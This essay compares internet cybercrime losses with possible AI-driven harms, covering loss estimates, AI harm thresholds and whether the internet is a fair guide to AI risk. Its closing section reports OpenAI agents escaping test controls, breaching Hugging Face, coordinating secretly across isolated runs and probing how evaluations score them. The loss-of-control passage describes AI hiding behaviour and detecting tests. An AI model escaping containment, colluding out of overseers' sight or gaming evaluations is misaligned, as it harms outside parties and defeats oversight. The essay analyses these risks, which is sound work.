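Economists often call a change worthwhile if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never actually pay them. On the figures in the first example, deploying the internet passes this test easily. That may not comfort the victims, since the losses could fall on only a few people. If losses of 0.5% of output all fell on one person in a hundred, each would lose half of the average person's yearly output, while everyone else enjoyed the benefits and bore none of the losses.

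Poorer people seem to have shared in the gains from deploying the internet before securing it. NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services* reports that the ten services were worth a larger share of income to people with less income and wealth, and to people in poorer countries. In some cases they were worth more in dollars too. Free services are the same for rich and poor, and people with little money can afford fewer paid alternatives.

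But these benefits go to people who use the services, and insecurity also harms some people who do not. An elderly patient who has never been online can die because ransomware has shut down her hospital's systems. Captives in scam compounds suffer harm that no internet user agreed to impose on them.

Consent is only partial even for people who go online. They choose to open an email account, but they can't inspect the security of the company that runs it, and they usually have no say in how their hospital or employer stores their records. Staying offline has also become harder as banks and governments move services online. Such limited consent justifies small risks, such as spam, better than it justifies the risk of losing one's savings.

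None of this means the internet should have waited, since a delay would have kept the benefits from everyone, including the poorer users who valued them most. Compensation is a more direct remedy for unfair losses. Banks that refund stolen card payments already spread the cost of fraud over all their customers, and a similar arrangement for other crimes would leave the total loss about the same but make it easier to bear. Refunds can't make up for deaths, and they would need limits because people who expect a full refund may be less careful.

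### What cheap measures could have done

Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM that standard measures would have prevented most of the damaging attacks so far. He listed antivirus software, firewalls, security training, regular backups and two-factor authentication. None requires a new internet, and experts had recommended them for decades. He inferred that firms had neglected them because security was not very important.

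A better argument for the critics, from the same facts, is that a basic security measure can be worth its cost even if no catastrophe occurs. Suppose a measure costs 0.05% of output a year and prevents a fifth of the losses in the example, or 0.1% of output. It saves two dollars for every dollar spent. Even if introducing it had delayed the whole internet by a month, society would have lost benefits worth 0.25% of a year's output, and the net savings would have made up for that within five years. The absence of a catastrophe therefore does not show that firms were right to do without such a measure.

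Firms may have had good reasons for some of these omissions. Security training takes up working hours, and an update can break old equipment, as the NHS knew before WannaCry. Some measures that look cheap therefore cost more than they save. But because of externalities, firms' decisions are poor evidence that the measures weren't worthwhile for society. Odlyzko conceded that companies which had lost large databases of personal information "now see that they were wrong", though he considered these companies a small share of all cases.

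Vardi wants governments to improve security through laws and regulations, as they did with cars. Drivers did not have to wait for engineers to design a safe car, and car makers kept innovating after governments imposed safety rules. The analogy supports minimum standards much better than it supports a long delay. It is limited, though, because regulators can count road deaths to see whether a rule works, while cybercrime loss figures are so poor that the effect of a security rule is hard to detect.

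Odlyzko's case against rebuilding everything from scratch is fairly convincing, since a large delay or a loss of openness would probably have cost more than it saved. His praise for the bean counters is less convincing, because cheap precautions could have paid for themselves without a rebuild. Programmers have long known how to eliminate buffer overruns, a common flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data, but Odlyzko acknowledged in 2019 that they still had not done so.

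## How much could AI add to these losses, and would anyone notice?

Some AI companies and lawmakers now define unacceptable harm partly in dollars. To judge whether an AI system might do that much harm, they need to know how large cybercrime losses already are. A tool that makes criminals 10% more effective would add $10 billion a year if current losses are $100 billion a year, and $1 trillion if they are $10 trillion.

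### What the thresholds cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's law on advanced AI models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with this law and with European rules, also uses the $1 billion figure, which is less than a hundredth of the economic threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*.

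The higher figure, OpenAI's, may change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September the company still used the existing framework to assess a new model, Astra. OpenAI uses the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars in losses to choose which capabilities to track, and then tests whether its models have them, so it doesn't wait for losses to reach that level before it acts.

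Ordinary cybercrime fits neither definition well. A thousand frauds of $1 million each cost $1 billion, but they are not a single incident. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, among other conditions. The California law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's or user's control. A gang that used a chatbot to write scam messages would not count under that law, however much it stole, although expert-level help with a biological weapon would count even if a person directed every step.

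Lukosiute and colleagues suggest that AI's addition to these losses could be overlooked because cybercrime does its damage through many small incidents. But they note that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk without requiring a single catastrophe, so it could cover a general rise in smaller attacks.

The cost of even a single incident can be hard to estimate before a reporting deadline. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, but estimates of what WannaCry cost still differ severalfold nine years after the attack.

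### How small an increase would be enough?

The percentage by which AI would have to raise losses to reach a threshold is:

Increase needed = threshold ÷ current annual losses

Lukosiute and colleagues estimate annual losses at $500 billion. They calculate that a 20% increase would add $100 billion a year, a 2% increase $10 billion and a 0.2% increase $1 billion. The table shows the same calculation for other baselines, including both ends of their 90% interval and the Cybersecurity Ventures prediction.

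| Current annual losses | To add $1 billion | To add $10 billion | To add $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| $500 billion | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| $10.5 trillion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Whether an AI model looks harmless or catastrophic can depend on the baseline estimate of cybercrime losses. If current losses are $100 billion, AI would have to double them to add another $100 billion, but if they are $10.5 trillion, an increase of about 1% would add that much.

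Lukosiute and colleagues consider 20% a modest increase that criminals could achieve by using existing methods more efficiently. If AI raised both the share of people who fall victim and their average loss by 10%, for example, total losses would rise by 21%. But about $100 billion of the $500 billion is defence spending, which does not grow automatically when criminals become more efficient. If only the other $400 billion grew, it would have to grow by 25% to add the same $100 billion. OpenAI's threshold is hundreds of billions, and even $200 billion, the lowest amount that fits the phrase, would require a 40% increase on the full $500 billion.

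The calculation also treats AI as a single cause, although each company sets thresholds for its own models. If five companies' models each raised losses by 4%, together they would add $100 billion a year, but each company could correctly say that its own share was only $20 billion.

### Would any useful software pass?

If cybercrime really costs $10.5 trillion a year, anything that makes criminals 0.1% more productive adds over $10 billion a year in harm. A better translation program or a faster laptop might do that. A rule against releasing software that adds $10 billion to cybercrime losses would then block much of ordinary technological progress.

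A more believable baseline weakens this objection but does not remove it. If baseline losses are $500 billion, a general-purpose tool would have to make criminals 2% more productive to cause $10 billion in additional losses, which is less likely for a translation program. But a productivity gain of only 0.2% would add $1 billion. The single-incident wording in California's law avoids most of this problem, because better translation is unlikely to cause a billion dollars of damage in one incident.

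A more serious problem with an annual threshold is that it counts harm but not benefits. The world economy produces about $114 trillion a year. A tool that made everyone, including criminals, 0.1% more productive would add $114 billion of output and, using the GovAI baseline, about $0.5 billion of cybercrime. The tool would have to raise cybercrime by about 23% for the harm to cancel the benefit.

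This comparison is a reason not to ban a useful model over a small percentage, but safeguards can still be worth their cost if they stop much of the criminal use and little of the honest use.

### Why the totals would not show it

Losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, rose by 26% in 2025, more than the 20% in the GovAI example. Nobody has established why. The average loss per complaint rose by only about 7%, to $20,700, so most of the increase came from a rise in the number of complaints.

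Lukosiute and colleagues argue that their estimate is too uncertain for anyone to detect the effect of AI. They are right that no one could detect it, but the main reason is that the share of losses victims report also changes. If that share were always 10%, a 20% rise in losses would appear as a 20% rise in reported losses, even to someone who didn't know the share and so couldn't work out the total. But if losses stayed the same and the share rose from 10% to 12.6%, reported losses would rise by 26%.

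Repeated surveys would avoid this problem but would be subject to sampling error. Suppose a survey finds 130 victims of card fraud, about as many as Breen and colleagues found, and the standard deviation of losses is three times the average. The standard error of the average is then 26%, so the surveys could not reliably detect a 20% rise in the average loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need roughly 3,500 victims in each of two surveys. At a victimisation rate of 1.08%, they would have to interview about 330,000 people each time.

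Even if researchers could measure the increase in losses perfectly, they would still need to know what criminals would have stolen without AI to work out how much of the increase AI caused.

### What the FBI's AI category counts

IC3 first reported separately on AI in its 2025 figures. It counted 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The category covers complaints that "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*.

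*FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (SecureWorld, 2026) attributes $632 million of the $893 million to investment scams, which is about 7% of all losses to such scams. Business email compromise accounts for a little over $30 million, or 1% of all losses to that crime. SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor because many victims cannot tell that AI generated a message or video. An FBI programme that warns people who are being drawn into cryptocurrency scams offers some support for this. Of the 3,780 victims it contacted in 2025, 78% did not know they were being defrauded, so they could hardly have known whether the criminals used AI.

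But AI could have added less than $893 million to losses. Suppose a gang that stole $10 million a year with human writers switches to a chatbot and steals $11 million. All $11 million involves AI, but AI added only $1 million. If the gang instead still steals $10 million but pays fewer writers, AI adds nothing to victims' losses. Some complaints may also mention AI only because the scammer was selling a fake AI investment.

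The $893 million in this category is consistent with a wide range of worldwide losses added by AI. If AI added a tenth of that amount and victims reported 90% of such losses, the worldwide figure would be about $0.4 billion. If AI added all of it and victims reported only 10%, the figure would be $34 billion. Counting complaints in which the victim never noticed the AI would raise both figures. The category could also grow quickly in the next few years just because more people have heard of voice cloning.

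### What experts expected from AI-built worms

People would notice a worm that caused $10 billion in damage, even if investigators could not tell whether AI had helped to build it. Halstead and Righetti estimated how much AI might raise the risk of such attacks. They argue that the main obstacle to these attacks is that they need rare, very powerful tools that let a worm spread through widely used software, like the stolen ones behind WannaCry and NotPetya, and such tools are hard to make. Individual hackers often released worms between 1998 and 2005, before security improved, so Halstead and Righetti expect many people would release them again if AI removed this obstacle.

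Cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records took part in a pilot survey between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents per wave. They first estimated the risk from worms if AI made no further progress. They then assumed a study had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build such a tool within three months of full-time work. By default, they also had to assume that anyone could download the AI model and run it without safeguards.

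Under those assumptions, the median estimate of annual damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Halstead and Righetti used a separate model to estimate the added damage at about $1–10 billion a year, but they counted only the first major attack.

These estimates assume that the condition holds, which it may not. For example, if the condition would raise expected damage from $10 billion to $30 billion a year and has a one-in-four chance of being true, it adds $5 billion a year to expected damage now. The medians could also change a good deal with a few different respondents. Respondents had read a draft of the study before answering, so their broad agreement with it about the size of the risk is weaker support than agreement from people who had worked independently.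 The respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release worms and how capable middling hackers already were.

### What newer models change

The survey's median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because AI became dramatically better at building attack tools in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. When they wrote, they did not consider their condition met, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards. But they could not rule out that a freely downloadable model of the same ability would meet it.

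OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, its highest level, for cybersecurity. The rating doesn't show that the survey's condition was met, because it describes what the model can do, while the condition concerned how many moderately skilled people would succeed with a model's help.

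The newer models make the survey's assumption about ability much more plausible, but its assumption about access isn't met as long as companies restrict the dangerous functions. The median respondent expected the risk to be lower with safeguards, and also if defenders had the model four months before everyone else, but respondents agreed little on how much either would help. They thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and several doubted that four months was long enough. Access may also spread without a company choosing to release a model, since OpenAI has reported attempts to copy its models' abilities, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

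### What defenders gain

The abilities that help attackers find flaws also help defenders fix them first. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. OpenAI also reported 304 critical findings in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, and sent proposed fixes to its maintainers.

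These numbers come from the company that sells the model, although Mozilla's severity ratings provide some outside confirmation for the Firefox flaws. The benefit could be large, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it. But the number of flaws found doesn't measure the losses prevented, because criminals might never have found some of them and some organisations may not install the repairs.

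Better software also does little against fraud, which accounts for most of the losses reported to IC3. A cloned voice can make a false payment request more convincing when the criminal places the call, but an employee who dials the number already on file will normally still reach the real supplier. SecureWorld therefore goes too far in concluding that firms can no longer rely even on calling back a known number.

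Lukosiute and colleagues think AI could reduce cybercrime on balance, though they expect large companies and rich countries to gain most from better defences. Suppose large organisations bear $150 billion of the $400 billion in crime losses, and everyone else bears $250 billion. If AI cuts the first group's losses by 20% and raises the second group's by 20%, total losses rise by $20 billion, or 5%. A survey of large organisations alone would show losses falling. Nobody has yet measured gains and losses across both groups, so the net effect is unknown.

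### What to measure instead

Lukosiute and colleagues propose tracking a representative set of crimes, weighting each by the damage it does. Researchers would collect signs that AI was changing each crime. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would then regularly estimate the effect. For example, if three crimes made up 50%, 30% and 20% of losses, and the panel thought AI had raised those losses by 10%, 40% and 0% respectively, the overall increase in losses would be 17%.

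The panel could look for traces of AI-written code in malicious software, or track what criminals say about AI tools on their forums. Both show whether criminals are adopting AI, but not whether they steal more with it. Criminals may also discuss AI tools because they are fashionable.

Researchers might learn more from changes in how scam compounds work, though these are hard to interpret. The compounds may need fewer captives to steal as much as before if chatbots replace forced workers, but they may want more if chatbots make each worker more productive. Researchers would therefore need to track the compounds' income as well as the number of people they hold.

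Controlled trials could more directly measure uplift, the increase in people's ability from using AI. Researchers would give similar people the same harmless test task, let half of them use an AI model and compare the two groups' success rates. If 5% succeed without the model and 25% with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. This result doesn't depend on an estimate of the global cost of cybercrime, but the panel would still have to judge how many of the people who gain this ability would commit crimes and how much they would steal.

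## Are the internet's losses a fair guide to AI risks?

Thirty years of internet crime have mostly caused losses that people could absorb. Whether we should expect the same from AI depends partly on whether the internet is the right precedent. A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will turn out, and AI belongs to several classes with very different histories.

### One case, several forecasts

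Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. In this made-up example, 75% of all 60-year-old women do, compared with 55% of those who smoke and 90% of those who run marathons. She belongs to all three groups, so the insurer has three answers. The group that matches her most closely is marathon runners who smoke, but the records may contain a dozen of them, too few for a reliable figure.

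Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every theory of probability that gives real guidance, not only those that define probability as a frequency. In his view, a probability always depends on a condition. The woman has a 55% chance given that she smokes and a 90% chance given that she runs marathons, and these figures are consistent. But Hájek concedes that this does not settle which figure the insurer should use.

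AI is harder to classify than the marathon runner. If it belongs with electricity and computers, we should expect large benefits and harms that societies learn to manage over decades. If it belongs with nuclear weapons, safety may depend on preventing most people from having it. Some people compare it to the arrival of a more capable species, such as humans, who drove many other large animals to extinction. These classes also contain few examples. An insurer has records of millions of lives, but historians count at most a few dozen general-purpose technologies, and only one species has come to dominate the planet.

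People also tend to choose a reference class that fits what they already expect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes three views of AI: an overhyped "mirage", a powerful but manageable "normal technology", and an "autonomous power" that people might lose control of. The internet will seem a natural precedent to someone who holds the second view but not to someone who holds the third, so citing it can hardly settle their disagreement.

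The federation's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) notes that nuclear weapons and the internet both began inside government, while AI involves many more private companies. This difference matters for regulators but is little help in estimating the size of future losses. It is more useful to identify what limited the internet's losses and check whether the same limits apply to each AI risk.

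### The case for the internet as a guide

Odlyzko pointed out that the internet came into wide use with poor security, yet the disasters experts predicted did not happen. Losses stayed bounded, and engineers fixed many of the worst weaknesses while people kept using the network.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI does good or harm mainly when people use it, and that its use spreads slowly even when the technology improves fast. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working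 methods around it.

Slow adoption gives people time to notice failures before much depends on a system. A tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a hospital software company, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in predicting it. Doctors could still diagnose sepsis themselves, so the tool's failure did not leave patients without any protection.

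In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan used internet security as a precedent. Software companies responded to worms by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and getting better at distributing updates. Governments did not restrict who could use a computer. For years, anyone could download some of the testing tools, which found flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools came to be used mainly for defence, partly because a company has deeper access to its own software than an attacker does.

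Restrictions might even have made the internet less secure. The American government once limited exports of encryption software and proposed a guaranteed way for it to read private messages, because it feared criminals would use encryption to hide. Court rulings and executive action later removed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, policy analyst Adam Thierer drew a general rule from such cases: people should be free to try new technologies by default, and anyone who wants to stop them should first have to show serious harm. He argued that planning around the worst cases keeps a society from reaching the best ones. Narayanan and Kapoor are more willing to regulate. They want rules for highly consequential uses and mandatory reporting of failures, and object mainly to limits on who can have powerful models.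 If everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could expose everyone, as happened when worms spread through Windows in the 2000s.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect manageable accidents, but it offers little protection against misuse. A criminal can use a new tool the day he gets it, even if a hospital may take ten years to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, so their case on misuse relies on defenders keeping up. They also concede that defenders have sometimes fallen behind, as when 15-year-olds could, for a brief period, bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. AI might let attackers get ahead again, with schools, hospitals and power grids at particular risk. The internet's history shows that defenders can catch up, but this is reassuring only if society can bear the damage in the meantime.

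Their argument also has an internal tension, because they reject numerical estimates of AI catastrophe on the grounds that it has no useful reference class. If that is right, the internet's record cannot show that a catastrophe is unlikely either. We can still learn from history how harm was limited. Software updates stopped worms for reasons we understand, and we can check whether those reasons apply to a particular AI risk.

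Critics doubt that the internet's losses are a fair guide to AI risks. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not make AI like earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly at all. Narayanan (2026) limits his own claim in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a discontinuity is coming, which data on past cybercrime cannot settle.

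### Why a good record can mislead

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that having little data should make us more worried about extremes. If a quantity follows a bell curve and we know its average and spread, the chance of a result five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If we have to estimate both from five observations, the chance of a result that far above our estimated average is about 1 in 200, because the true spread may be much larger than the spread of those five.

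Weitzman combined this with the idea that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer a person is. If the harm from ever worse outcomes grows faster than their probability shrinks, the expected harm has no upper limit, and the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends on the worst outcome the analyst chooses to include. He was writing about the climate, but he named runaway computer systems among the other possible catastrophes.

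William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's result depends on special assumptions, which imply that people would give up almost everything to avoid a minute chance of ruin. Robert Pindyck pointed out that if harm has a ceiling, even a very high one, its expected value is finite and an ordinary cost-benefit comparison is possible. Infinite expected harm would also be a poor guide to policy, since one could make the same argument about many technologies, including those that might prevent a disaster. These are good objections to treating the expected harm as infinite, but Weitzman's point still holds for small samples, which include a few decades of bounded losses.

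The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need material that is very hard to produce, but Bostrom suggests that physicists could not have known this beforehand, and that cities might not have survived if anyone could have made the weapons in a kitchen. The internet would be a grey ball, and the fact that we drew it safely is little evidence that the next technology will be safe.

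One weakness of this picture is that it ignores how the balls affect one another. A later invention may protect us from an earlier one, much as vaccines make some diseases less dangerous. Many people also dislike the remedies Bostrom considers, which include surveillance of nearly everyone and much stronger global government. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, largely accepts that widely available AI could enable catastrophes. But she thinks strict efforts to stop it spreading would fail and damage freedom, so she prefers making society more resilient. Someone can therefore reject the comparison with the internet and still favour some of the policies that worked for the internet.

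Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments could control nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and AI has nothing equivalent. This is a strong argument against relying on control, but it gives little reason to worry less about the danger, since Bostrom's concern was technology that could do great harm and has no bottleneck.

A large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for governments. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early on thin evidence may lead to useless or harmful rules, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. According to the report, current systems cannot escape human control in a catastrophic way, but they are improving at some of the abilities they would need to do so. It also says models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real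 use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than restrictions on demonstrated harm, especially when they fall on innocent people. They would rather spend money on defences that help whatever happens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also urges governments and companies to prepare society for AI's effects, but as a complement to limits on what models can do. Preparation has a clear advantage when the danger is uncertain, because a hospital with good backups is better off even if no AI ever attacks it. Preparation helps much less if the harm would be too large to recover from.

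### Two ways to lose $500 billion a year

On the internet, waiting for evidence was fairly cheap because most of it came from small losses. Compare two hypothetical worlds. One loses $500 billion to cybercrime every year, as in the GovAI estimate. The other has no cybercrime but faces a 0.5% chance each year of a catastrophe that costs a full year of world output, about $114 trillion:

Expected yearly loss = 0.5% × $114 trillion = $570 billion

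The two expected losses are similar, but the first is much easier to reduce. Suppose a bank has 200,000 customers, 1% of whom fall for payment fraud each year, and it tries a new check on half of its customers. If 800 of the customers with the check lose money and 1,000 of the others do, the gap is far too large for chance to explain. The bank can then extend the check to everyone, and other banks can copy it. The experiment takes a year and causes no losses that would not have occurred anyway.

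Nobody can test a precaution against the catastrophe this way. At 0.5% a year, it happens once every 200 years on average. Even after four catastrophes, or about 800 years, the standard error of the estimated yearly chance would be half the estimate. If a new safety rule halved the danger, nobody alive today could tell from the record of disasters. People would have to rely on laboratory tests, near misses and theory, and they might not be able to recover from the first failure.

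Losses also hurt more when they come all at once. Economists often assume that each halving of income hurts people equally. Under that assumption, if the catastrophe took 5% of output for 20 years, the expected harm would be only slightly greater than that of a small certain loss with the same expected cost. If it took half of output for two years, the harm would be 39% greater than that of the certain loss. If it took 90% for a little over 13 months, the harm would be more than 2.5 times as great, although the dollar cost is the same in every case. Insurance can spread the cost of fraud over many customers, but there is no one outside the world economy to compensate it for a catastrophe.

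The 0.5% is only an illustration. If the real chance were 0.005%, the expected loss would be $5.7 billion a year, about 1% of the loss from ordinary cybercrime, and most security money should probably go to fighting fraud. The internet's clean record is consistent with both figures, so we can't use it to judge which is closer to the truth.

### Four AI risks compared with the internet

The internet's losses stayed bounded for several reasons. Most attacks could take only what one victim had, and most victims' systems failed independently. People could usually restore data or refund money, and they often made repairs before the damage spread far. Criminals looked for new flaws, but the flaws were passive, so a flaw in Windows did nothing to stop Microsoft from fixing it.

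The table applies these five conditions to four risks from AI. The entries are judgements, and those for loss of control are the most disputed.

| Condition | AI-assisted fraud | Attacks on infrastructure | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per event | What the victim has or can borrow | High, but probably limited | Possibly millions of deaths | None known |
| Independent failures | Mostly | Partly; many systems share software | No; infection spreads | Doubtful; copies share flaws |
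| Reversible harm | Partly, through refunds | Mostly, except deaths and ruined equipment | Mostly not | Possibly not |
| Repair faster than spread | Often | Sometimes | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Passive hazard | Yes, though criminals adapt | Yes, unless an AI agent runs the attack | Yes, though pathogens evolve | No |
| Internet comparison | Holds | Partly holds | Mostly fails | Fails |

**AI-assisted fraud** closely resembles existing internet crime. A cloned voice may persuade more people, but they cannot lose more than they have or can borrow. Narayanan and Kapoor note that marketers and phishers can make the same request for a persuasive email, so a model that refused it would block honest users too. Email filters and browser warnings work whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and companies can keep improving them. How much AI adds to these losses is unknown, but even a large increase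 would consist of many separate cases that banks and the police could learn from.

The comparison is weaker for attacks on infrastructure. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut off power for at most about 1.4 million person-hours. To be catastrophic, an attack on the American grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, according to a study by Matthew van der Merwe summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page. That is 16.8 billion person-hours, some 12,000 times the loss in Ukraine. Even Hurricane Ida's blackout in Louisiana caused only around a hundredth of that disruption.

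A gap this large is good evidence that such an attack is very difficult, though AI could make it easier. Operators can often restart a grid within days, but some large transformers take more than a year to replace. AI might also slow repairs. WannaCry and NotPetya exploited a flaw that one Microsoft update fixed, but Scientific American describes a prototype AI worm that does not depend on a single weakness. A worm that could find another way in would be much harder to stop with one update, although segmented networks and offline backups would still limit the damage. Researchers kept the prototype in an isolated virtual environment, and nobody has shown that such a worm would work well outside a laboratory.

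**Biological misuse** differs from internet insecurity mainly in the size of the harm. Covid-19, whatever its origin, shows how large that harm can be. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the pandemic's first two years. Those deaths are permanent, whereas backups can often restore data lost in a cyberattack. The virus also spread quickly between countries. Regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines about 11 months after scientists published its genome, which was extremely fast for a vaccine but slow compared with the spread of the disease.

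The dispute is mostly about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor say bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already online. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make these harder to obtain. Decades of online information have not led to a man-made pandemic that anyone has attributed to terrorists, which is encouraging. But a model that answers a beginner's questions and corrects his mistakes may offer more than information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. We cannot tell from the internet's record how much difference that help would make, and if the difference is large, we may find out only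 after an attack.

**Loss of control** means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. None of the five conditions clearly holds here. Unlike a software flaw, a capable system with a goal its developers did not intend might hide its behaviour or work around attempts to correct it, and its copies might all do the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations resolved the question. They also think dangerous behaviour would show up early, because an organisation will not give a system important decisions until it has done well with minor ones. For example, it would stop using a robot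 that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster.

The AI Futures Project objects to using this category to justify giving such risks low priority. The asteroid supports that objection to some extent. Astronomers were right to take a 2% chance seriously, and they had seven years to make better measurements. Calling a risk speculative justifies waiting only if we will learn whether it is real before it can do harm. The argument about early tests also depends on a system behaving the same way when the stakes are low, which is less certain if it can recognise a test. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, and AI may well help detect it. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan also said that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people study them. The likelihood of the risk remains in dispute, and if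 it is real, the internet's losses offer little guidance on its size.

### What the Hugging Face breach adds

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026 during internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. They got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described these actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

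Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can find support in what followed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found no effect on OpenAI's customer data or on how its products worked. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked the safeguards of released models. Outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, checked the key findings. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* describes the agents' movement through the network as not fundamentally different from what security teams already face, except that agents could work faster. Limiting what each account can access would help against both human and AI attackers.

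But the agents also behaved unlike an ordinary software flaw. *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam, 2026) reports that hundreds of them coordinated across separate test runs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. An estimate of the risk that treated each agent as a separate experiment would have been badly wrong.

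Detection was also slow. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) traces the breach to a test on 7 May. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, 74 days after the test. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and that the agents also reached other outside systems.

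METR's account suggests that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to escape human control. They do not seem to have sought lasting power. Less reassuringly, this narrow aim was enough to lead them into another company's systems. A sufficiently capable system can do serious damage in pursuit of a narrow aim if the controls around it are weak.

The breach partly confirms the prediction that bad behaviour will appear in testing, before anyone trusts a system with important work. But the argument depends on tests being low-stakes, and this one harmed an outside company. A more capable model might do much more damage before anyone noticed. OpenAI has said it is strengthening its safeguards, but a fix after one incident does not show that the next model will stay contained.

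Hugging Face's chief executive called the attack "unprecedented" and asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He also wanted the details released for the industry to study. That request may matter more than the computing power, because other companies can learn from a near miss only if its details are public. People learned to secure the internet from many small failures. Where a catastrophe would be too rare or too final to learn from, near misses are the closest substitute for those failures.
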